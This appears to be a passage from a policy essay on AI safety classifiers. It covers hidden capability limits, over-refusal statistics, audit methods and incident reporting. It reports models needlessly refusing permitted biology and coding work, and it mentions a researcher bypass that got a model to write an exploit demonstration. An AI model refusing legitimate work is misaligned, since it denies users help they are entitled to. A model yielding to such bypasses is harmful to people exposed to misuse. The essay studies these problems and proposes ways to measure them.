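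*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Some critics had a professional interest in unrestricted access, but the critics also included former Anthropic employees and safety experts who usually side with the company.

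Within two days, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible. It kept the restriction, but flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did in biology and cybersecurity. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category.

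Making the safeguard visible risked more false positives. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that someone who sees each block can reword the request until it gets through, so the classifier has to cover more variations, including harmless ones. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic said it had chosen one to release the model quickly with very few false positives. It told Goldman that users might now see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

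Anthropic had estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That estimate is little help in judging whether the protest was justified, because people objected that they could no longer tell whether the limits had caused a weak answer from Fable 5, even on requests that the safeguard never touched. They also learned about the limits from a document, not from using the model.

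The change also makes later complaints harder to interpret. Users can complain about blocks once they can see them, so complaints about AI-development requests should rise even if the classifier makes no more mistakes. A company that judged the new policy by the number of complaints could wrongly conclude that users had preferred the hidden version.

### A reported bypass and a stricter classifier

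The next change to Fable 5's safeguards came from a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around them. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

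The government let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after 19 days. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It admitted that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much.

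Anthropic's own tests suggested that the bypass added little danger. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Under the threshold rule, a report that doesn't raise the estimated harm is no reason to block more requests. This change resembles capture more than any other change to these models, though the pressure came from a government rather than from customers.

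But that conclusion relies on Anthropic's account, and the company had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor. Its post does not explain the government's reasoning. Officials may have worried less about the vulnerabilities in the report than about what else the same method might unlock. A company facing an indefinite shutdown could also reasonably accept some extra false positives rather than have no model to offer.

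One report had interrupted access for every user, and no number of complaints about over-refusal could have had a comparable effect in three days. To address this, Anthropic proposed grading bypasses by severity and began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The grade would depend on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon report would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would help only if governments accepted the scores, and companies would have a reason to keep the scores low.

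### Biology questions

Complaints about over-refusal were most common in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost everything blocked. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks and that the blocking became a running joke. One person said the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

On August 7, 59 days after the launch, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, describing harmless uses in detail. They then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask about lab results, symptoms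 and schoolwork, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier still catches harmful requests. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests, of which 900 were harmless and 100 were harmful, and the new one flags 150 of the same requests, an 85% drop. If those 150 include all 100 harmful requests, the company has eliminated 850 mistaken flags without missing any of the harmful ones. If they include only 80, it has eliminated 830 mistaken flags but now misses 20 harmful requests.

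Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate. It has published other evidence about misses. For example, by launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a technique that opened up a wide range of harmful behavior. Those tests measured how hard it is to defeat the safeguards on purpose rather than how many harmful requests get through without any tricks, and they took place before the biology classifier changed.

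It's also unclear whether complaints caused the change. Anthropic says it intentionally blocked almost all biology at launch because the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months. Before users could complain, it had already promised to narrow the safeguards. Complaints may still have influenced which harmless uses the new rules describe, or made the work more urgent. To tell, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic had planned in June and how the plan changed.

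### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic presented its next model as a response to customers. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists improvements in price, data retention and safeguards, all of which customers had given feedback about. Anthropic said its new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before".

Part of that reduction comes from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not supposed to do, but it may not develop ways to exploit them. Suppose the old classifier flagged 100 requests, of which 40 were searches for vulnerabilities and 60 were ordinary debugging. Allowing the searches reduces the number of blocks by 40% even if the classifier is no better at recognizing harmless code. Only the remaining reduction could come from greater accuracy. Programmers benefit either way, but only the reduction from the policy change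 depends on the new policy being safe to count as an improvement.

Anthropic also describes the 60% as the average fall in interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. This is different from a fall in false positives, because interventions include correct blocks. The description of the biology figure changed too. In August it was a fall in all biology-related fallbacks, but in the announcement of Fable 5.1 it was a fall in how often the safeguards fire on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. With the 1,000 requests in the earlier example, an 85% fall in mistakes would leave 135 mistaken fallbacks. If all 100 correct ones remained, total fallbacks would have fallen by only about 77%. Both claims could be true, but readers can't infer one from the other.

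In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable in cybersecurity. Even so, the updated safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they remained more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. A company can thus make a model more convenient to use while deliberately continuing to block requests it considers harmless.

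Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* says that many queries about biology and cybersecurity still go to less capable models, and gives no new figure for false positives. Professionals can apply for looser safeguards through verification programs, which the company had recently expanded, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to complaints to reduce over-refusals. In two of the tests it uses to compare models, one of computer use and one of business tasks, Fable 5 scored zero on the tasks that safeguards interrupted. A company that competes on such scores would want fewer interruptions even if its users never complained.

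### Complaints about openness and complaints about the boundary

The protest over hidden limits was about openness, while the complaints about archery and biology were about what a safeguard restricts. A company needs different evidence to judge each kind of complaint.

Anyone could confirm the complaint about hidden limits by reading the system card. It would have been just as valid coming from one person, and Anthropic could accept it without learning more about how dangerous the requests were. The company had to weigh the extra false positives, but it didn't need to know whether the critics were typical users. OpenAI faced a milder complaint of this kind in April 2025. It had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later promised to explain even small changes.

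Judging a complaint about where a safeguard draws the line requires knowing how often it blocks harmless requests and how often it lets harmful ones through. For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI published test results on harmful answers but no figure for refusals. For Fable 5's biology classifier, Anthropic published a figure for fallbacks but none for harmful requests the classifier missed. Both companies may have had the missing figures, but without them, outsiders couldn't judge whether the benefit to users was worth the risk.

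The speed of a company's response is a poor measure of who has influence over it. Anthropic promised visible limits within two days and trained a stricter classifier within 18 days of the export controls, but took 59 days to loosen the biology safeguard. This might mean that critics on social media and government officials have more power than students asking for help with biology homework, or it might reflect how hard each change was to make. Adding a notice is easier than retraining a classifier, and blocking one known technique is probably easier than teaching a classifier to tell a medical question from a dangerous one.

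### Why the cases can't settle who has influence

We know about these cases because a company changed something and announced it. When a company ignores equally loud complaints about another safeguard, it usually announces nothing, so outsiders have no case to study. Suppose users complain loudly about 100 safeguards in a year, and the company loosens 20 of them for unrelated reasons. If it describes each change as a response to feedback, outsiders will see 20 cases in which complaints seemed to work, even though the complaints had no effect.

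Companies have a reason to credit user feedback for changes, since customers like to hear that someone listened. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback". This may well be true, but the company would have had the same reason to write it if it had already planned the changes. Companies could also understate the influence of complaints, since one that had given in to pressure over a dangerous subject would prefer to say that its classifiers had improved.

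Even the basic facts of a case can be hard to reconstruct later, because a company can change a classifier on its own servers without changing the model's name. For this reason, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which describes an outside test of Fable 5 on harmless academic questions, warns that its results are a snapshot. A complaint that "Fable 5 blocks biology" could be accurate in June and wrong in August, so undated complaints about the same model could contradict one another even if each was accurate when it was made.

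## Measuring both errors without waiting for complaints

OpenAI published test results on harmful answers for GPT-5.3 Instant but no refusal rate, and Anthropic did the reverse for its biology classifier. A company can measure both errors by having reviewers check random samples of its traffic. A blocked request then has the same chance of reaching a reviewer whether or not the sender complains. Drug-safety agencies took a similar step when they began searching health records for injuries instead of relying only on reports.

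### How the FDA checks reports against health records

Researchers call this method active surveillance. The FDA launched its Sentinel Initiative in 2008, began with a pilot called Mini-Sentinel and started the full system in February 2016. According to its *What's Happening with Sentinel*, the system covers about 138.7 million people whose insurance claims and health records are still accumulating. Insurers and other data owners keep the data, run the FDA's queries and return only totals. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* points out that, unlike voluntary reports, such records show how many people took a drug and what happened to them later.

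Health records supported a signal from reports about olmesartan, a blood pressure drug. The FDA (2013) had 23 serious reports of chronic diarrhea with severe weight loss. All the patients improved after they stopped the drug, and in 10 cases the illness came back when they took it again. The agency then searched Mini-Sentinel and Medicare records for diagnoses of celiac disease, which resembles this illness. Among people who had taken their drug for at least two years, the diagnosis was more common with olmesartan than with similar drugs. Cases were few, and the FDA questioned how accurately doctors had recorded the diagnosis, but the comparison suggested that the problem was specific to olmesartan.

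Health records did not support the warning signal from reports about the asthma drug montelukast. By 2019 the FDA (2020) had found 82 reports of suicide among people who took it, 48 of them too incomplete to assess. A Sentinel study of 457,377 asthma patients found no increase in self-harm compared with inhaled steroids. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates in the two groups, was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). But the study included only four suicides, two in each group, so it could hardly test whether the drug raised the risk of suicide, the most serious concern. It also missed anyone who felt worse and stopped the drug without seeing a doctor. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* reports that later research has been mixed.

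The FDA nevertheless required its most prominent warning, partly because people with hay fever have many other medicines. This fits the threshold rule, because a restriction that places little burden on patients can be justified even if the probability of harm is low.

Active surveillance can also give the wrong answer. After the blood thinner dabigatran reached the market, the FDA received unexpectedly many reports of bleeding. NHS's *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel* recounts that Mini-Sentinel found 1.6 cases of gut bleeding per 100,000 days of use, compared with 3.5 for the older drug warfarin, and that the agency attributed the surge to stimulated reporting. But a later FDA study of 134,000 Medicare patients (2014) found 28% more major gut bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin. The patients in the first analysis were younger on average,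 and its method allowed less adjustment for other differences between the two groups. Publicity may well have inflated the number of reports, but they correctly pointed to a higher risk.

### Random samples of blocked and allowed requests

An AI company has an advantage over the FDA because it can draw samples from nearly everything its safeguard decides. Suppose that in one month a classifier blocks 50,000 requests and allows 100 million. Reviewers grade 1,000 randomly chosen blocks and find that 950 of the requests were harmless. The 95% margin of error for a share s in a sample of n is

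±1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n),

which here is about 1.4 percentage points. So 95% of the blocks were over-refusals, or about 47,500 in the month, give or take 700.

Even so, the classifier wrongly blocked only about 1 in 2,100 harmless requests. The threshold rule may justify the blocks. If 5% of blocked requests would have led to harm, blocking them is right on average as long as a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. The blocked requests could still include a group, such as questions about houseplants, that the company has no reason to block. The company can also use the share of blocked requests that were harmless to interpret the number of complaints per blocked request.

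Misses are much harder to measure. Suppose reviewers also grade 3,000 randomly chosen allowed requests and find no misses. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. (Statisticians call this shortcut, 3/n, the rule of three.) The company would know the number of over-refusals to within 700, but there could be anywhere from 0 to 100,000 misses in 100 million requests.

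Grading more requests improves the estimate only slowly. To show that fewer than one allowed request in a million is a miss, reviewers would have to grade 3 million requests without finding a miss. At two minutes each, that would take 50 people one year.

Publicity can distort audits too. If thousands of people copy a prompt from a viral post, it will fill the sample of blocked requests. The company can limit this by taking at most one request from each account and reporting copied prompts separately.

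Audits go out of date as people find new uses for a model. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a method that raises an alarm when the traffic reaching a classifier changes. The method detected 91.5% of the changes and raised a false alarm in 5.6% of the comparison streams, where nothing had changed. Such an alarm gives the company a reason to repeat the audit early, though it can't show whether the classifier has become worse.

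### Looking where misses are likely

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on allowed requests that the classifier scored just below its threshold. Because they deliberately oversample these requests, they must weight the results. For each band of scores, they multiply the number of requests by the share of misses in the sample, then add up the bands. With invented numbers, 3,000 reviews might produce this:

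| Classifier's score | Allowed requests | Requests sampled | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Lower | 99.9 million | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The company now has 40 real misses to study and can estimate that the upper band contains between 1,400 and 2,600 misses. A simple random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them.

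But the weighted sample is less informative about the lower band. Even if reviewers find no misses in the 1,000 requests sampled there, the miss rate could still be 0.3%, or 300,000 misses. A single miss in that sample would count as 99,900 and raise the total estimate from 2,000 to about 102,000. The most worrying misses may also be in the lower band, because a well-disguised harmful request gets a low score. The company can partly address this by choosing some of the sample with a different classifier, which may not miss the same requests.

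Estimates of rare events can have wide margins of error even when the sample is huge. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) used Mini-Sentinel data on 507,874 first doses of the vaccine RotaTeq. It found about 1.5 extra cases of a bowel obstruction per 100,000 first doses, with a 95% range from 0.2 to 3.2. The upper limit is 16 times the lower one, but the evidence was enough for the FDA to require a label change, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *FDA Approves Required Revised Labeling for RotaTeq*.

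Sampling is almost useless for measuring the gravest misuse. If two people in a month seek serious help with a biological weapon, a random sample of 3,000 requests has about a 0.006% chance of including either. The company therefore needs adversarial testing, in which experts pose as these users and try to get past the safeguard. This testing shows how often attempts succeed but not how many people make them, and its estimate is accurate only if the testers are as skilled as real attackers.

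Testers should try harmless requests too. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked several Claude models to screen genetic sequences, some of which coded for toxins. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the benign ones, compared with 76.4% and 6.6% for Opus 4.8. Only the difference on benign sequences was too large to be chance, so Sonnet 5 turned away nearly six times as many harmless sequences without clearly stopping more harmful ones. The detection rate also changed about tenfold depending on whether the researchers counted refusals as detected hazards or left them out.

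### Running a new classifier silently

Before a company replaces a classifier, it can run the new one on real traffic without letting it block anything, which engineers call a shadow deployment. Both classifiers process the same requests, so a difference in their results can't come from different users, as it may have with dabigatran.

Reviewers then need to grade only the requests on which the two disagree. Suppose that in 10 million requests, the old classifier flags 5,000 and the new one 2,000, with 1,000 flagged by both:

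| Flagged by | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier only | 3,960 | 40 |
| New classifier only | 940 | 60 |

Switching would spare 3,020 harmless requests and stop 20 more harmful ones. Outsiders would need a comparison like this to judge the 85% cut in biology fallbacks.

A silent trial can't reveal harmful requests that both classifiers miss. It also can't show how people will react to the new classifier, since they may reword a request when it is blocked.

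Anthropic ran such a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It produced the 0.05% flag rate for the final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe. They also give figures for three other designs:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
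| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about an eighth as much computing power as the two-stage design but refuses 14 more queries in every 100,000. That may be a sensible trade, especially as the designs also differ in how well they resist attacks, but it shows that companies have to weigh refusals against computing power as well as safety.

The size of Anthropic's improvement depends on which earlier version it is compared with. The first version of its system, from 2025, added about 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real queries. Refusals fell by 87% from that rate, but by only about a third from the rate of the previous generation in the table. All of these rates count correct refusals along with mistaken ones, so nobody can tell how many of the refused queries were harmless without grading a sample of them.

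### Over-refusal benchmarks

Benchmarks are a cheaper test, and outsiders can run them too. Researchers write harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and count how many a model refuses. XSTest and OR-Bench, the best-known early collections, date from 2023 and 2024. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran 5,914 benign prompts on six current models and found the early collections nearly saturated, meaning that they leave little room to tell the models apart.

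They can still separate older and smaller models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 models that anyone can download. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
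| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two errors were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), though with so few models a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. A company that publishes only a refusal rate therefore tells outsiders very little about its misses. Moving one classifier's threshold still trades one error for the other, but a better model can make fewer errors of both kinds, as Qwen did compared with Llama.

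Newer benchmarks cover kinds of input that early ones did not. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take audio and found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the benchmark's harmless queries and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. The models refused less often when the researchers also described the background in writing, so they had probably failed to use context already in the recording.

These percentages don't predict how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause one. For example, Anthropic's first classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false-positive rates of 1.50% on easier chemistry questions and 26.05% on an expert-level set. A company that looked only at its overall refusal rate would not notice that its safeguard refused many harmless questions from expert chemists. Larger classifiers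 generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so some mistaken refusals of specialists come from a decision to save on computing.

The choice of benign prompts can change which filter looks better. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured how much more often two filters blocked harmful prompts than benign ones. With ordinary benign prompts, the gap was 87 percentage points for the first filter and 80 for the second. With benign prompts chosen to be difficult, the gap was 22 points for the first and 71 for the second. The first filter is at least as good for casual users, but much worse for people whose legitimate work sounds dangerous.

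### Disagreement among graders

All of these methods rely on someone deciding which requests are harmless. In the sample of 1,000 blocks, two reviewers might agree that 900 requests were harmless and 40 harmful, but disagree about the other 60. The harmless share would then be somewhere between 90% and 96%, a wider range than the margin of error alone would give. A company that wants to loosen the safeguard will be tempted to count the disputed cases as harmless, so it should publish the whole range.

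Misses are probably harder to grade than refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two language models used as judges agreed closely about over-refusals but differed substantially about which answers were harmful. Small grading errors also matter more when real misses are rare. If reviewers mistakenly call 1 in 1,000 harmless exchanges harmful, they will find about three false misses in a sample of 3,000, which the company would scale up to 100,000 misses. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss.

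The company must also find the refusals. A classifier records each block, but when a model declines on its own, the only record is its written answer. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a filter that searched for typical refusal phrases and very short answers. A hand check confirmed 63 of the 67 answers it flagged, or 94%, with a 95% range from 85% to 98%. The other four were long, substantive answers with a refusal phrase in the middle. The check covered only flagged answers, so it couldn't show how many refusals the filter missed.

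Measuring watered-down answers requires a finer scale than yes or no. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a scale from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a refusal that also rules out safe related requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation. The scale is useful for finding watered-down answers because a partial answer gets its own score, 2, but its upper half mixes how much the model withholds with its tone. A plain refusal scores 3 and one that cites a policy scores 4, although neither gives the user much help. A company that wants to estimate C_r should grade the lost help separately from the tone.

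### Private conversations and later harm

Random audits require the company to read conversations of users who neither requested nor expect a review, whereas people who complain usually expect one. The company could sample only users who consent, but they may differ from other users, just as people who complain do.

Sentinel suggests a partial solution. An automated grader could run where a business customer stores its conversations and return only counts of each type of error. The AI company's reviewers couldn't read those conversations to check the grader, but they could compare its judgments with their own on conversations from people who agreed to a review. They would then have to assume that it performs as well on the rest.

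Much of the harm also happens after the conversation. Sentinel can detect a later hospital visit, though it misses people who never went to a doctor. An AI company usually sees what the model wrote but not whether a fraud victim lost money or a user acted on bad advice. Reviewers can estimate how many answers might have contributed to harm, but the company needs outside evidence, such as surveys, court records or studies of medical notes, to learn how many did.

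### Why published figures are incomplete

Companies that measure both errors may still publish only one, because customers welcome a fall in refusals, while a miss rate can lead to bad press and lawsuits, and a detailed one could show attackers where to try. *SIRF* (2026), which describes a classifier for risky content already in commercial use, withholds traffic volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals for compliance reasons. It reports that the classifier released good samples equivalent to 20% of an older system's false positives. Without the number of false positives, readers can't tell whether that means 50 users or 50,000.

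A company can easily defend keeping its exact thresholds secret, but an attacker would probably gain little from learning that its reviewers found between 1,400 and 2,600 misses in a broad category such as fraud. If the company won't publish even that range, it could show it to someone outside who has no stake in the result.

### What complaints add

Samples show how common an error is but often not how it affected people, so the company still needs those people to describe the consequences.

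Complaints can also reveal problems missing from the records. Patients who took montelukast told the FDA that doctors had not discussed the drug's risks with them, and *Montelukast deprescribing in outpatient specialty clinics* lists such testimony among the reasons for the warning. An insurance claim shows that a doctor prescribed a drug but not what the doctor said about it. The testimony also put pressure on the FDA. Fitzgerald (2020), in *FDA to Require Boxed Warning for Montelukast*, writes for a patient organization that had campaigned for the warning and celebrated that its voices "were heard". That pressure alone doesn't make the decision an example of capture, since patients were the right people to ask whether doctors had warned them, even though they couldn't show that the drug caused suicides.

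Finally, reviewers tend to find only the errors listed on their form. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, and reviewers who graded answers only for forbidden content would probably have passed most of the flattering ones. Once users had described the problem, the company could add it to the form and grade old conversations again. If 30 of 1,000 randomly chosen answers from before the update were flattering, compared with 90 of 1,000 from after it, the company would know that flattery had roughly tripled, however many people had complained.

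## Designing channels that hear both sides

Complaints can show a company what to add to its audits, but only if people can reach the company and its staff act on what they learn. Most companies already have several channels, but differences in who can use them and how quickly anyone responds favor some complaints over others.

### The channels companies have now

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers. The company can see which answer a user rated, but usually not what happened afterward, and people who don't use the product can't rate anything. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that some developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms don't always include a question about what the harm was.

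Users also complain on company forums, where popularity can affect who gets heard. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one participant asked other regulars to like the first post because their likes "carry greater weight". The extra weight may affect only a thread's prominence, but if staff read prominent threads first, the forum's most active members partly choose which complaints staff see.

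People who find a way around a safeguard have better channels for reporting it than people who run into a needless refusal. Anthropic started a program on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit bypasses of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock. In an earlier program, Anthropic paid $25,000 for a prompt that could remove all of a model's safeguards at once, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. No AI company seems to pay for reports of over-refusal. This partly makes sense, because finding a serious bypass can take days of skilled work, while anyone can stumble on a needless refusal. But paying only for bypasses probably means they are better documented than needless refusals.

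Public incident databases accept reports from anyone. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors filter submissions before publishing them. Wei and Heim found that such databases often lack the details needed to learn from an incident, and that AI companies take little part in them. In their proposal for public reporting, Dai and colleagues add that most entries are news events involving many different AI systems, so even a large collection reveals little about how any one model behaves.

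| Channel | Who can use it | What they provide | Who decides | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | Users | A rating of one answer | The company | Changes in training |
| Company forums | Users | A public description | The company, perhaps influenced by likes | A reply or a link to a form |
| Bug bounties | Security researchers | A bypass that staff can reproduce | The company | A fix and sometimes payment |
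| Incident databases | Anyone | Mostly news reports | Independent editors | Publication |
| Verified access | Professionals who can prove who they are | Identity documents and a description of their work | The company, sometimes with a government | Looser safeguards for that applicant |

### Verified access for professionals

In a verified-access program, the company checks who someone is and loosens its safeguards for them. The threshold rule supports such programs. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask for a working exploit would misuse it, but only 1 in 100,000 verified professionals would. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the company should refuse the general public's requests and help the professionals.

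Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized attacks on systems, developing exploits | Organizations | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | None |

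Individuals need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic retains data from most participants to look for misuse, and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Approved users may still run into mistaken blocks.

OpenAI's program for security work also requires a government ID, and since September 1, 2026, individual members have needed a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. One applicant who failed the identity check asked for help in the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. Support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the program did not allow retries or appeals at the time.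 Identity checks also make mistakes. If the model wrongly refuses a legitimate researcher and the identity check then wrongly rejects them, the company won't learn about either mistake unless the researcher can appeal.

The developer who wrote the angry post about Claude Code, ./techtipsy, knew about Anthropic's program and objected to the wait, the ID check and the data retention. They switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weights model, and used it to fix the problem. When a user like this leaves, the company receives fewer complaints even though its safeguard hasn't improved.

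OpenAI's biology programs give some reason to think that verified access favors the well connected. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and they request an application through their account representative. Its *Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, which an independent biologist would struggle to show. Anthropic's security program is more open. Bug hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for the Defense tier, and a small testing firm can qualify for the Red Team tier with a year-old registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These rules favor people with credentials more than people with contacts. Some bias of this kind is unavoidable, because an attacker could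 easily fake any evidence that everyone can supply.

Verified access can also make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose a safeguard wrongly blocks 1,000 people, of whom 100 are professionals, and the professionals send 60 of the 100 complaints. If all the professionals get verified access, complaints fall by 60% but wrongful blocks fall by only 10%. The company also stops hearing from the people best able to explain what the safeguard gets wrong. It should keep auditing blocks among unverified users, and publish approval rates and waiting times for each kind of applicant. Neither company seems to publish these figures.

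### What other industries have tried

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They described each system by its purpose, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the incident came to causing harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterward.

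A reporting channel's purpose affects most of its other design choices. A channel can help an industry learn from mistakes or hold someone responsible for them, but doing both is hard because people won't admit mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Aviation separates the two by having pilots and others report problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

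Railroads copied aviation's incident reporting system, also with NASA as administrator, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined. So a trusted administrator isn't enough if companies see little benefit in taking part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would join such a system voluntarily, because the companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

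Mandatory reporting can work, but companies exploit vague rules. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws that require companies to report data breaches. Where companies had to notify the state attorney general, consumers' complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Complaints can fall even if crime does not, but a law that tells more people about breaches should, if anything, lead to more complaints.

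Gailmard and colleagues, who examined 11 reporting systems, recommend combining mandatory and voluntary reporting for AI. Companies would have to report a narrow list of severe events, while users and others could voluntarily report anything else. They argue that a broad mandate would overwhelm an agency with unimportant reports.

How the recipient uses the reports also matters. Dai and colleagues compare the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau with the vaccine database VAERS. The bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. Officials who monitor VAERS look for events that people report unusually often, and they have found real side effects this way. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from patterns in the bureau's complaints. This is weak evidence about the bureau, since agencies don't always disclose what prompted an investigation.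 But academics have found worrying patterns in the same complaints, so the data could support this kind of monitoring.

An AI company needs to answer the nurse whose question it blocked and also find out how many other nurses it blocks. Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people report their own experiences with a particular system, the administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action. They suggest borrowing much of the process for disclosing flaws that Longpre and colleagues described in 2025, such as a standard worksheet. But they point out that flaw disclosure usually means fixing one problem at a time, without looking for patterns.

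### What the law requires

The main AI laws require companies to report serious harm, but most barely address needless refusals. According to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had mandatory incident reporting specifically for general-purpose AI as of November 2025. China's August 2023 rules also require companies to give users a way to report problems.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 sets a similar duty, normally with a 15-day limit, for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. The timetable for high-risk systems has been under revision since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed postponing it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage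 to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights, though Wei and Heim find the definition somewhat ambiguous. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act, but a needless refusal usually doesn't breach it.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state must also give the public a way to report these incidents. The term covers harm from catastrophic risks, defined as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers injuries or deaths caused by stolen models or by loss of control over a model, and some cases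 in which a model deceives its developer. A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify.

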